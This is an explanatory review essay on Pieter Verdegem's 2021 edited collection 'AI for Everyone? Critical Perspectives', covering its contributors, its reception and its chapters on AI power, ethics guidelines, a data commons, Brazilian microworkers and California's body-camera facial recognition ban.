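# "AI for Everyone? Critical Perspectives" (2021), edited by Pieter Verdegem

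## The book, its contributors and its reception

*AI for Everyone? Critical Perspectives* (2021) is a collection of fifteen chapters by twenty authors on who gains and who loses from artificial intelligence (AI). Pieter Verdegem edited it and wrote the introduction. He was then Senior Lecturer in Media Theory at the University of Westminster in London, where he studied the political economy of digital media and the effects of digital technology on society. University of Westminster Press published the peer-reviewed book on 20 September 2021. It has 310 pages and is free to download. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share it for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit the authors and do not share altered versions.

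In the introduction, Verdegem argues that whoever holds power over AI decides who benefits from it, and most of the chapters address some aspect of that claim. He also discusses Google's programme "Advancing AI for Everyone", whose name the book's title echoes with a question mark.

The book is part of Critical, Digital and Social Media Studies, a series edited by Christian Fuchs, a media theorist who formerly directed Verdegem's research institute at Westminster. Verdegem sits on the series' editorial board. The series publishes work on power, ideology and "digital capitalism", and its earlier titles include *Marx and Digital Machines* and *The Fight Against Platform Capitalism*. Readers can therefore expect a book with a settled political outlook, from authors who mostly regard capitalism as part of the problem.

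### The terms the book relies on

Critical theory is a kind of social theory that studies domination in order to increase human freedom. It is associated with the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and sociologists. A conventional study of facial recognition might measure how often the software misidentifies people. A critical theorist would also ask who gains from watching whom, and whether the people being watched could refuse.

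Verdegem uses political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and the state shape what a society produces and who gains from it, to explain why the book was needed in 2021. He writes that only a few corporations have the computing power and enormous datasets needed to develop AI systems, and the money to hire the best researchers. He names Amazon, Alibaba, Google and Tencent, and adds that the COVID-19 pandemic had made the world more dependent on them.

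Verdegem admits that AI has no universally accepted definition. The name dates from the mid-1950s, when the mathematician John McCarthy and colleagues met at Dartmouth College in the United States to find out whether machines could simulate human learning and decision-making. They defined AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, which leaves intelligence undefined. Verdegem also uses a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts approaches to AI by whether the system should think or act, and whether it should do so like a human or rationally. He thinks "acting like humans" comes closest to what people now mean by AI. The classic version of this approach is Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a person in conversation with it cannot tell it from a human.

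The book is in practice about machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. An older program might turn down a loan because a programmer had written a rule about income, whereas a machine-learning program identifies from thousands of past loans which sorts of applicant tended to repay. Its decisions can then repeat any unfairness in those loans, which is one reason the contributors pay so much attention to where data come from.

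Verdegem's shortest definition of AI is computer programming that learns from data and adapts to it. Taken strictly, this excludes expert systems, which follow rules supplied by people, although he calls them an older type of AI on the same page. The inconsistency matters little because few of the book's arguments depend on expert systems.

The last distinction is between narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and general AI, which would have broad, human-level abilities. Verdegem reports that some computer scientists and philosophers think general AI is impossible, while others think it is possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. He concludes that critics do better to focus on narrow AI because it already affects daily life on a massive scale. He published this judgement in 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book's examples are facial recognition, self-driving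 cars, translation software and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It was easier to distinguish narrow from general AI with systems like these.

This choice also explains why the book barely discusses existential risk. Verdegem's list of the harms that writers have attributed to AI or predicted from it includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that AI may contribute to the end of humanity, but the index lists only one page for existential risk. The book gives far more space to discrimination, surveillance, low pay and the concentration of wealth.

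### Three parts

After the introduction, the chapters fall into three parts.

"AI: Humans vs. Machines" has four chapters on what machine intelligence is and how closely it resembles human intelligence. The contributors disagree on the underlying question of whether humans have a special standing that technology ought to respect. Wolfgang Hofkirchner defends a "digital humanism", while Dan McQuillan argues from posthumanism, the view that no sharp line divides humans from the rest of the world.

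The five chapters of "Discourses and Myths About AI" concern how people talk about AI and what they think it should be and do. Rainer Rehak's chapter shows why the choice of words might matter in practice. People still use words such as "learning" and "deciding" without enough critical distance, according to a summary of the chapter in *Book published* (2021) by the Weizenbaum Institute, the German research institute where he works. Officials who believe that a program can really understand a case may let it settle claims for social benefits or judge court cases.

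"AI Power and Inequalities", which also has five chapters, addresses the question in the book's title most directly. Verdegem says that this part deals with the root of the problem, because who benefits depends on who has the power to decide. Its chapters examine how companies organise the AI business, what new inequalities might follow and how people can resist them. Two are case studies, one of a California law that stopped police from using facial recognition and the other of Brazilians who do piecework for global AI platforms.

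### Who wrote it

Verdegem makes a claim about the authors as well as the subject. White men, most of them older and from mathematical disciplines, have dominated AI research, he writes, whereas this collection has "a strong diversity in authorship and discipline". The contributors' notes at the back of the book allow a partial check. Sorted by where they worked in 2021, the twenty authors look like this:

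| Country | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 | Westminster, Strathclyde, Cardiff, Goldsmiths, York |
| United States | 4 | American University (two), University of Illinois Chicago (two) |
| Australia | 3 | Sydney, Deakin, Trusted Autonomous Systems |
| Brazil | 2 | Unisinos, University of Santa Cruz do Sul |
| Austria | 1 | Institute for a Global Sustainable Information Society |
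| Canada | 1 | Toronto |
| France | 1 | ESCP Business School |
| Germany | 1 | Weizenbaum Institute |
| Netherlands | 1 | Utrecht |
| Slovenia | 1 | Ljubljana |

The book's twenty authors worked in ten countries, a good spread for fifteen chapters, but eighteen of them worked in Europe, North America or Australia, and none worked in Africa or Asia. Where people work is a poor guide to where they come from or what they know. Asvatha Babu, for example, was a doctoral candidate in Washington writing her dissertation on police use of facial recognition in Chennai, India. Still, the book's contents favor the same regions. The index is only a rough measure of coverage, but it shows large gaps. It lists seven pages for "Global South", a common name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Six are in the chapter by Rafael Grohmann and Willian Fernandes Araújo, the two authors based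 in Brazil, and the seventh is in the chapter Babu wrote with Saif Shahin. China gets four pages, very little for a book about power over AI, especially since its editor counts Alibaba and Tencent among the leading AI companies.

The claim is more accurate for discipline, at least by comparison with AI research. Ten of the 20 contributors had posts or doctoral places in media, communication or journalism, and an eleventh, Jenna Ng, taught film and interactive media, so this is still mainly a media studies book. The other nine included a lawyer, a criminologist, a business school dean and a retired professor of technology assessment. Some had moved between distant fields. McQuillan, who has a doctorate in experimental particle physics, taught in a computing department and was writing a book on "Anti-Fascist AI". Alkim Almila Akdag Salah completed a doctorate in art history before joining Utrecht's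 department of information and computing sciences. S. Kate Devitt, the chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, drew on epistemology and cognitive science and had published on ethical AI in defence.

The contributor notes do not give ages or ethnicities, so they cannot be used to check Verdegem's contrast with "white" and "older" scientists. The twenty contributors range in seniority from three doctoral candidates and a postdoctoral fellow to full professors, and none listed a technology company or a trade union as an employer. That matters a little because Lina Dencik, in the final chapter, criticises debates on governing AI for leaving out the voices of workers. Grohmann and Araújo did, however, carry out research on workers.

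### What readers made of it

The book appears to have received only one full review, by Yanling Zhu of the University of Glasgow in the *International Journal of Communication* (2022). She admires the range of disciplines and the "rich case studies", and finds "remarkable nuances" in how the last part handles the opposition of human and machine. She singles out Benedetta Brevini's chapter on how European policy documents present AI, and concludes from it that governments need to legislate on how companies and states collect, own and use data.

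She complains that the book has too little theory of AI ethics and governance, which limits how deep the case studies can go. She would also have liked more on how regulation and control work in practice. She finds the future that the contributors portray "unpromising", with the state manipulating data-driven technology or large companies exploiting it, and she wants more help in imagining an alternative.

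Zhu's criticism is partly fair. Several chapters do offer ideas about governance: Angela Daly, Devitt and Monique Mann write on "good data", Dencik on what she calls data justice unionism, and Babu and Shahin on the making of an actual ban. But Zhu has a point about the mechanics of regulation. The index lists three pages under "regulation, of AI", two of them in an early survey chapter, and nine under governance. Timing may account for some of this. The European Commission proposed its AI Act, the first broad law on the subject, in April 2021, when the book must have been close to finished. The index has entries for the Commission's 2020 White Paper but none for the Act.

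Zhu would like a framework that connects technological change with "the regulation of cultural spaces", but this part of her request calls for a different book. Her review refers to the BBC and to the time when national broadcasters dominated public communication. These are the concerns of a media policy scholar. Verdegem's contributors write about policing, welfare, art and piecework, and broadcasting is marginal to their subject.

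In 2022 the book was also shortlisted for a British academic prize from the Media, Communication and Cultural Studies Association (MeCCSA). Other scholars nominate works for these awards, and a panel chooses among them. The judges called the book "original and timely" and said it challenged technological determinism (the belief that technology drives social change by itself) and showed the lasting importance of power in the study of mass communication (MeCCSA, 2022). *Dr Pieter Verdegem's book shortlisted for prestigious MeCCSA award* (University of Westminster, 2022) lists the category as edited collection of the year. The only other edited collection on the association's list was a Routledge volume on romance and social bonding. The publisher's page for Verdegem's collection mentions the shortlisting but not a win, so the book probably did not win.

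The judges and Zhu both treated the book as a contribution to the study of mass communication, which is consistent with the field of its editor, its series and half its authors. Their responses don't show how widely its argument spread among lawyers, economists or the computer scientists whose work it criticises.

Few readership figures are available. Philippa Grand, who managed the press, spoke in August 2022 of "impressive global usage figures" but gave no numbers. In 2025, the university's repository, which lists the book under Verdegem, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), showed 435 views and 999 downloads. This excludes downloads from the press's own site, where most readers would presumably go first, so the total may be much higher.

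The book's influence is easiest to trace in Verdegem's later writing. In 2022 he published an article on the commons (resources that a community owns and runs together) as an alternative to the concentrated power of large technology companies. In 2024 he and Andrea Medrado published "Participatory Action Research in Critical Data Studies", which examines AI through what they call a "South-North approach". They also published a Portuguese version in a Brazilian journal. Their approach addresses the collection's narrow geography, though they may not have intended it as a correction.

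In a more recent article, *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities*, Xiao and Verdegem (2025) revise the method by proposing to combine political economy with cultural studies, which examines how people make meaning in everyday life. According to *Pieter Verdegem publishes new article on critical AI research in Sociology Compass*, by his research institute, CAMRI, the article builds on his earlier work, including the 2021 collection. Political economy can show how power gathers in a few large companies, but it is less useful for studying how individuals and communities bargain with AI systems, resist them or adapt them to their own purposes, so the article draws on cultural studies for this. Xiao and Verdegem also ask researchers to examine forms of power other than class and to use ethnography, the close observation of people in their own settings.

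## Power and the limits of AI ethics

Most contributors take for granted an argument Verdegem makes in his introduction, *Why We Need Critical Perspectives on AI* (2021). He begins with the economics of the AI industry and ends by demanding political change.

Few companies have the computing power, data and specialist staff that advanced AI requires, and Verdegem thinks the market favours those few. A platform becomes more useful to each person as more people join it. Its owner can use their data to improve the service, which attracts more people, who supply more data. Verdegem calls this a data-feedback loop. A newcomer with a better idea has no users and therefore no data, and if it succeeds anyway, one of the dominant companies can buy it. The industry therefore tends towards oligopoly or monopoly, and a few organisations decide what AI everyone else gets and what it is for. Verdegem counts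 governments among these organisations, so he would not see a state monopoly as a solution.

The loop is the weakest step in the argument. It describes a search engine well, because the owner learns from every click whether a result was useful, but it applies less well to a system that learns mainly from text anyone can collect from the web. The argument can hold without it, though, because computing power and staff are expensive for everyone.

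Verdegem uses a theory of power to explain why concentration in the AI industry is a political problem. He takes his general definition of power, "the capacity of actors to accomplish things in the world", from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, and his distinctions between kinds of power from John Thompson. Economic power is the ability to accumulate resources for production, such as a chain of data centres. Political power is the authority to coordinate people and their dealings with one another. Symbolic power is the ability to shape meanings and, through them, other people's actions. Verdegem finds economic power in the infrastructure of AI and political power in the categories it uses. For instance, someone must decide which labels a hiring program may attach to applicants, who rarely have a say in the decision.

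### AI ideology in European policy

Verdegem's example of symbolic power is AI ideology, which presents one vision of AI as inevitable. This serves those who gain from that vision and hides the alternatives. He takes the idea from B. J. Berman, who argued in 1992 that AI helped fit people into a capitalism reorganised around microelectronics and weakened their resistance to it.

This is hard to test, because a critic can treat almost any hopeful remark about technology as ideology. Brevini (2021), in *Creating the Technological Saviour*, at least tries it on real documents, the European Union's policy papers on AI from 2018 to 2020. These include two communications from the European Commission, the ethics guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group and the 2020 White Paper. She looks for myths, meaning stories that make a political choice look like common sense. Such a myth may be partly true,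 but she is interested in which questions people stop asking once they accept it.

She finds three: that AI will solve humanity's biggest problems, that its arrival is inevitable and urgent, and that it will surpass human intelligence. Her evidence on urgency is the most convincing. The Commission warned that European industry "cannot miss the train", and wrote in the White Paper that hospitals and other public services must "rapidly begin to deploy" products that rely on AI. It was calling for fast deployment before anyone had asked whether a particular hospital needed the product.

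Brevini's evidence for the other two is thinner. She quotes the expert group's hope that AI would increase "human flourishing" and interprets it as "solving all problems of society". The experts were more careful, calling AI "not an end in itself" and writing that it "can help" with goals such as gender balance and tackling climate change. Her evidence on superior intelligence includes the Commission's true but narrow remark that trained algorithms classify objects more accurately than humans in a growing number of cases.

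Brevini does not explain how she chose her passages, and she gives little weight to those that point the other way. By her own summary, the Commission also meant the White Paper to address the risks of AI, and planned legal requirements for high-risk uses. It proposed the AI Act a year later, so the myths did not make regulation unthinkable. Brevini could fairly answer that her subject is ownership, which the Act does not address, and the environmental harm from AI's use of energy and scarce materials and from its electronic waste.

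Her claims about who took part are better supported. The expert group had 23 members from industry, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. She also lists corporate funding for academic research, including $7.5 million that Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich for work on AI ethics. She calls the drift of decisions from governments to boardrooms "the privatisation of public policy".

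### What ethics guidelines leave out

Brevini complains that when officials do consider inequality, they treat it as a matter of ethics. Verdegem values AI ethics but sees several weaknesses in its guidelines. He thinks too few places contribute to them, citing a survey that found the work concentrated in North America, the EU, Japan and a handful of other countries. He adds that guidelines take so long to write that the technology may have changed by the time they are finished.

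Companies can use AI ethics for ethics washing, either by exaggerating their interest in doing good or by advertising their ethics while neglecting their legal obligations, so that the ethics takes the place of regulation. Even sincere guidelines don't give governments a plan for making policy. Verdegem cites Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on racial bias in technology, to show how vulnerable critics inside a company are. In his account, Google fired her in December 2020 after she accused it in an internal email of silencing marginalised voices.

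Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021), in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, also object to what the guidelines contain. Drawing on the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, they observe that accountability, privacy and fairness recur across the guidelines, and that engineers find these values easiest to express mathematically. Many guidelines contain no outright prohibitions and do not address AI's social and ecological harms or its political abuse.

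They also challenge the obvious remedy of giving the principles legal force. In 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that bound federal agencies and included a principle on protecting civil liberties. His administration then used its authority over the agencies to make them lower regulatory barriers to AI. The three authors call such moves "law washing". A binding rule can be as empty as a voluntary one, or worse, so the enforcement Verdegem demands helps only if the rules themselves are good.

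### The Asilomar principles

Verdegem criticises the Asilomar AI Principles in more detail than any other set of guidelines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised a conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017. According to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), its staff distilled a list of principles from months of research and discussion, and the attendees then debated and edited it. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 entries: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One is that the prosperity AI creates should "be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".

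Verdegem calls the Asilomar AI Principles valid but complains that nobody in particular has to carry them out. When California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had earlier credited them with "real teeth", but he meant that they mentioned superintelligence and existential risk by name.

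Verdegem also writes that tech giants "including Google, Facebook and Apple" back the initiative. This is probably a misreading of the endorsements, which the Future of Life Institute attributes to AI research leaders at those companies rather than to the companies. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists the conference's sponsors as Alexander Tamas, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. The Future of Life Institute says philanthropic donations covered all the $2 million it spent that year.

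Verdegem is right, however, that people from large companies were heavily involved. According to Conn's list, three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee held posts at Microsoft, Google and IBM. Speakers came from Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook and Apple, and Musk, who gave money and sat on a panel, ran Tesla and SpaceX. In Verdegem's terms, this is mostly symbolic power. Employees of large companies helped to define "beneficial AI" even though their employers did not sponsor the event, which supports his theory better than his account of the event does.

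He is also inconsistent. He treats AI4People, a European initiative with its own list of ethical principles, much more kindly and praises its recommendations as comprehensive, even though he names Facebook, Intel and Microsoft as its business partners.

### Verdegem's three principles

Verdegem proposes a "radical democratisation" of AI to redistribute power over it. "Radical" here means going to the root. His three principles come from Wright, who named the values he thought a decent society needed and capitalism failed to provide. Comparing them with the closest Asilomar principles shows where Verdegem adds something.

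| AI should... | Wright's values | Nearest Asilomar principle |
|---|---|---|
| be accessible to everyone | equality and fairness | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| represent everyone | democracy and freedom | control of advanced AI should respect and improve civic processes |
| be beneficial to everyone | community and solidarity | AI's prosperity should benefit all of humanity |

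The Asilomar participants asked whoever controls AI to respect democratic life, whereas Verdegem wants everyone to have a say in which AI gets built, as a counterweight to companies and the state. He also wants systems to represent the whole population fairly, so they do not discriminate.

On accessibility, Verdegem prefers equal access to equal opportunity, quoting Wright's judgement that it is "sociologically more appropriate". He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that equal opportunity requires only a fair start. If every school received the same AI tutor, one could say that all pupils had equal opportunity, even if some had no internet connection at home. Equal access concerns what people can actually use throughout their lives. Verdegem extends it to future generations, so it also covers the environmental effects of AI.

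For the third principle he borrows a definition from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who judges a machine by how far people can expect it to achieve "our objectives". The choice is odd because Verdegem has just advised critics to concentrate on narrow AI, while Russell is concerned with keeping control of machines as they become more capable, including machines more capable than people. Russell also sat on the Asilomar organising committee. The word "our" is a bigger problem. A program that detects welfare fraud may achieve a ministry's objectives perfectly while harming the people it investigates. Russell's definition does not settle whose objectives count, which is the question about power that Verdegem accuses others of avoiding.

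Verdegem's three principles are open to the same criticism he makes of the Asilomar principles. He writes that development "must be democratised", without saying who must do it or what happens if they refuse. The lack of a plan may be excusable in an introduction to a collection of essays, but it would then be just as excusable in a conference statement.

### Good Data

Daly, Devitt and Mann are more practical. They derive four "pillars" from the contents of a book on "good data" that they edited in 2019. Community means that people should control data about themselves and decide together how to use it. Rights extend to animals, plants and the environment as well as humans. Usability covers fitness for purpose, fairness, consent and whether a community can run a system without depending on outsiders. Politics means that data should help citizens challenge the existing order.

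They argue conceptually and do not test the pillars on a system. They assume that some moral facts may hold everywhere while others depend on culture. Deciding what is "good" therefore requires consultation in each case, especially with people who usually aren't asked, and sometimes the good choice is to collect no data.

To put this into practice, the authors draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's four means of regulating technology: law, code, social norms and markets. European data protection law already combines law and code by requiring designers to build privacy into their systems, though the authors question how well this translates into software. Markets have produced the Fairphone, a phone intended to be ethically made, and workers at Google and Amazon have resisted practices they objected to. The authors also look to Indigenous Data Sovereignty, a movement of First Nations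 peoples who ask whether anyone should collect data at all, and if so, who. New Zealand's government had drafted a charter that would bring a Māori perspective into the algorithms it develops or buys.

Not all of their examples live up to the pillars. A software engineer developed DoNotPay, which writes letters contesting parking fines. It may well help people who lack the money or education to argue for themselves, but it is a business, and they don't describe its users having any control over it. They acknowledge that such projects are ad hoc and that no significant body ensures consultation or oversight. Charities seldom have the technical staff to do better. Governments have the resources, but the authors distrust them too, citing Australia's RoboDebt programme of welfare surveillance.

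They suspect that the "best" data would require replacing neoliberal capitalism, and they settle for "better" data in the meantime. This is a sensible start and gives companies, workers, teachers and lawmakers something to do. But they don't explain what happens when a powerful company refuses. Zhu noticed roughly the same gap when she asked for more on regulation and control.

### The commons as an answer

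Verdegem expands on his introduction in *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022). The journal received the article on 4 September 2021, sixteen days before the book came out, so it is a companion to the introduction rather than a reply to its critics. He treats AI as a general purpose technology that changes whole economies, like the steam engine or electricity. Societies already regulate electricity and telecommunications in the public interest, and he thinks AI needs similar democratic control.

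He also gives figures for concentration. Amazon's stock-market value rose from $63 billion in April 2010 to $1,749 billion in April 2021, and Apple alone had bought 29 AI companies since 2010. The acquisitions are better evidence, because Amazon's value also reflects its shops and warehouses and is a weak measure of its control of AI.

Verdegem's alternative is a commons owned by the community, with an answer for each of the scarce ingredients:

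- For data, he suggests trusts. A trust stands between the people who generate data and the organisations that want it, and allows only agreed uses.
- For computing power, governments would pool money to build public facilities.
- For expertise, better funding would help universities to keep researchers whom companies now hire away.

These proposals do name people who could act. A parliament, for example, could fund a public supercomputer next year. He is much vaguer on ownership. He sees "a solid case" for placing the technologies that produce AI in public and collective hands, and recommends cooperatives in which different groups share control. He doubts that breaking up the giants would work, because a social network is useful because it connects everyone. But he names no law, purchase or tax by which the public would acquire what the companies own, so he has answered his own objection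 only for the part of the programme that those companies could most easily accept.

### Has power become more concentrated?

All this matters much less if Verdegem is wrong about the industry, but large technology companies' spending suggests that he was right about computing power, because no university or cooperative can compete with it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion on capital expenditure since 2023 and are expected to spend another $745 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley analysts counted roughly $3 trillion in further commitments that seven large technology companies keep off their balance sheets.

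Spending commitments do not necessarily give companies control, however, because they are also liabilities. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Meta's free cash flow fell 91 per cent in a year. If demand disappoints, these commitments will look more like a mistake than a source of power.

OpenAI and Anthropic now make some of the strongest AI models in the world, but neither appears among the leading AI companies that Verdegem names in the introduction. The giants evidently did not keep all the talent and data to themselves. The newcomers still rent much of their computing from them, however, and account for about half of the cloud orders at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a news post on an engineering society's blog. The suppliers also depend on the newcomers, since losing two such large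 customers would badly hurt their business.

Experts on AI risk share Verdegem's worry. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them to assess 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The panel placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, they gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They also judged that users and the public are most vulnerable to AI risks overall, while developers and governments bear most responsibility for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch gives the responsible parties the wrong incentives. Their argument is close to Verdegem's, but does not draw on critical theory. The percentages, as they note, are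 averages of opinion, and some of the experts may have been thinking more of governments than of companies.

The developer of an open-weight model releases the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable machines can run and modify it. A company that can switch to a free model has less to fear from Google or Microsoft than Verdegem's argument implies. Still, the developer alone decides what to train and whether to release it. Open weights greatly improve access, Verdegem's first principle, but give people almost no additional say in what gets built, which is his second.

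In a survey commissioned by One Project, Coding Rights identified 234 organisations, cooperatives, companies and projects in Africa, the Americas and Europe that are developing parts of a possible AI commons. *AI as commons* argues that community-controlled AI is already viable because running a useful system no longer takes enormous computing power. Training a leading model still requires that much computing power. The essay also recalls the free-software volunteers of the 1990s, who hoped that GNU/Linux, an operating system anyone could use and change, would spread power more evenly. But large technology companies built their businesses on it, and many of the volunteers earned nothing directly from their work.

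## Capital, labour and collective control

In *The Social Reconfiguration of Artificial Intelligence*, Steinhoff (2021) asks whether the public could turn AI made for profit to other purposes, the reverse of companies profiting from free software. He takes the problem from Jasper Bernes, who examined logistics, the systems that move goods around the world. Bernes objected to the common Marxist assumption that anything capitalism builds must have some use beyond capitalism.

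### Could the public take over AI?

Steinhoff divides the problem into whether a technology would be useful to a society not run for profit (utility) and whether people could take it over and keep it working (feasibility). He thinks Marxists have written plenty about utility but neglected feasibility.

Marxists have proposed two main uses for AI: planning the economy and automating work that nobody wants to do. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could never do all the calculation an economy needs, whereas markets do it through prices. The Soviet Union and socialist Chile tried to solve this problem with computers that were too primitive, and some Marxists think AI could now succeed. Steinhoff accepts both uses as useful, but he repeats Bernes's warning that usefulness has to be argued for rather than assumed. For example, a society that stopped making goods designed to wear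 out would have less to ship, and might need less planning.

He is more pessimistic about feasibility. AI depends on data centres, power stations and poorly paid workers scattered around the world, and people can hardly take over a system they cannot see as a whole. Even experts often cannot explain a model's output. When companies say they are "democratising" AI, they usually mean offering simpler tools, which hide the underlying code and leave users little scope to invent new applications.

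The parts of an AI system also depend on each other. Bernes observed that revolutionaries who seized a port would find it useless without the rest of the shipping network, and would have to keep trading with capitalists to use it. Steinhoff thinks AI is similar, because whoever took it over would also need the cloud data centres, their energy supply, and a source of data, which at present often means surveillance. Models also go out of date. If a city replaced its red STOP signs overnight with purple triangles reading HALT, a model trained on the old signs would fail. A society that changed its whole way of life might find many of its inherited models useless.

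The port comparison is less convincing now, because a port is useless in isolation but an open-weight model works without its developer's network. The road-sign example is also weaker than it seems, since companies have to retrain their models when the world changes and a public body could do the same. Steinhoff's argument still applies to training the next leading model.

He bases all this on other people's research and calls it open to revision. His main reason for hope is the data commons, in which people share data willingly and keep some control over it. The DECODE projects tested parts of this idea in Barcelona and Amsterdam. He also suggests a "counter-AI" of resistance, in which users withhold their data in "data strikes" or deliberately corrupt it.

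### The logic of algorithms

AI may be hard to turn to other purposes partly because its owners designed it for their own. Prodnik (2021) makes this case in *Algorithmic Logic in Digital Capitalism* about large, overlapping systems such as Google's search engine and Facebook's news feed. He derives four features from a review of the literature, each with causes in capitalism and effects on society.

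| Feature | Causes under capitalism | Social effects |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Owners guard trade secrets, few users have the expertise to understand the systems, and the systems keep changing | Nobody outside the company can hold it to account |
| Datafication, or turning activities into data | More data improve the product and help companies to predict and control behaviour | Mass surveillance, concentrated ownership of data, and biased decisions that look neutral |
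| Automation | Companies save on labour and gain speed over competitors | A faster pace of life, changes to cities and homes, and lost jobs |
| Instrumental rationalisation, or judging everything by its use for a narrow end | Companies design for profit | Isolation, domination and alienation |

Once one company gains an advantage by feeding personal data to its algorithms, competition forces others to do the same or fall behind. Prodnik calls this "algorithmic necessity". His best example is high-frequency trading, where firms designed their systems for speed because trading even microseconds faster could make money. Programmers, whose work is less hectic, largely replaced human traders.

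Prodnik's evidence on jobs is less certain. He cites an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that computers put nearly half of American employment at risk, and an OECD estimate that 14 per cent of jobs in its member countries were highly automatable. As he acknowledges, the gap between these figures shows how much such estimates depend on method. Both also measure what machines might be able to do, not what employers will choose to automate.

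Prodnik insists that his four features are not inherent in algorithms, but he offers no example from outside capitalism. An army or a secret police force might want systems that are just as opaque and collect as much data. He also describes the features as tendencies that protest or regulation can counteract. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any decline in surveillance could be attributed to those counteracting forces.

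### California's ban on facial recognition

Prodnik mentions a court decision to stop facial recognition as one of the counter-tendencies. In *'Not Ready for Prime Time'*, Babu and Shahin (2021) study an attempt to stop it through legislation. California's governor signed the Body Camera Accountability Act (AB-1215) in October 2019, and it took effect in January 2020. It barred police from installing, activating or using biometric surveillance in connection with an officer's camera or the data from it. Biometric surveillance identifies people by physical features such as their faces.

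The ban was much narrower than a ban on police use of facial recognition. It did not cover other sources of images, and it exempted mobile fingerprint scanners and the editing of footage to hide people's identities. It was set to expire on 1 January 2023, after three years, so any further restriction needed a new law. The first full draft, by Assembly member Phil Ting, had no expiry date and would have made police liable for damages of up to $4,000 plus legal fees.

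To find out why the bill shrank, Babu and Shahin collected 148 documents from February to October 2019: 96 news articles, 14 legislative documents and 38 items from organisations on either side. They read these line by line and grouped the arguments by theme.

Supporters of the bill said that scanning faces in the street was like making everyone show identification all the time. A sheriffs' association replied that people could not reasonably expect privacy in public. On safety, police groups warned that a ban could drive away large events, including the 2028 Olympics. Supporters answered that witnesses and victims would avoid officers whose cameras could identify them.

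The argument about discrimination changed during the campaign. At first, supporters stressed that police already watched Black and Latino neighbourhoods too closely. On 13 August 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, announced that Amazon's Rekognition software had wrongly matched 26 California legislators, including Ting, with police mugshots. Ting said the technology was "not ready for prime time", and the press increasingly treated discrimination as a software fault. Two weeks later legislators amended the bill to expire in 2027, and on 6 September they changed the date to 2023.

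Babu and Shahin think the test helped to weaken the bill. If inaccuracy is the reason for a ban, a more accurate program removes that reason. Yet even perfectly accurate software could be used to track protesters, and improvements in accuracy might mainly help police find people in neighbourhoods they already target. Babu and Shahin draw on the legal scholar Nicolas Petit, who distinguishes rare, random harms to individuals, which courts can deal with as they arise, from predictable harms to whole groups, which lawmakers need to prevent in advance.

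This is a good argument about campaigning but a less convincing explanation of what happened. Legislators had removed the $4,000 figure in April, long before the test. Ting's April draft already mentioned inaccuracy, and in June the sheriffs were mocking the idea of banning software until it was flawless. We also cannot tell from the documents what legislators agreed in private. Babu and Shahin concede that other factors may have mattered and that the test may have helped the bill pass at all.

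### The people who train AI

Prodnik emphasises the jobs that automation destroys, but companies also hire many people to make automation work. Much of this labour is microwork, small online tasks that a company distributes to many people. Grohmann and Araújo (2021), in *Beyond Mechanical Turk*, study Brazilians who do microwork, concentrating on the platforms Appen and Lionbridge rather than Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known microwork site.

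In a typical task, a worker opens an app on her phone and answers questions about a series of advertisements. One interviewee, a law student called Tarcila, had 30 to rate. A company can use thousands of such answers to improve the program that decides which advertisements people see. Other workers correct a voice assistant's replies, transcribe recordings or check whether a Facebook page belongs to a real business.

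Between February and April 2020, Grohmann and Araújo observed the two largest Facebook groups they could find for these workers, one with more than 4,000 members and the other with more than 1,000. They also followed WhatsApp groups, interviewed 16 workers through messaging apps and surveyed another 15.

The workers liked being able to work at home and being paid in dollars. One did her tasks while watching television, and another while looking after her six-year-old son. But most treated the work as a side job because it did not cover their needs, even though many were otherwise unemployed. Grohmann and Araújo give no hourly or piece rates, so readers cannot calculate what anyone earned. They do report that one payment service charged three dollars per withdrawal, and that a bank could take as much as 25 dollars to receive a transfer.

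Workers complained mainly about insecurity. Some platforms made workers report their own hours and then disputed the total. Daiana, a dentistry student, sometimes accepted the platform's figure because she could not prove hers. Faulty apps stopped people from working, and one woman received a warning for missing her quota while a bug locked her out.

Workers also took on tasks they were not qualified for. Tarcila applied for a project in German without speaking the language, and others relied on Google Translate for English. This may be the most interesting finding for people who use AI, because platforms advertise their data as reliable work by skilled annotators.

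The sample is too small to show how common any of this was. Grohmann and Araújo found participants through LinkedIn contacts and online groups, so they probably missed workers who were less connected. They call the research exploratory but conclude that AI platforms practise a form of colonialism that reinforces inequality between North and South. Interviews in one country are not enough to establish that claim, though they can illustrate it.

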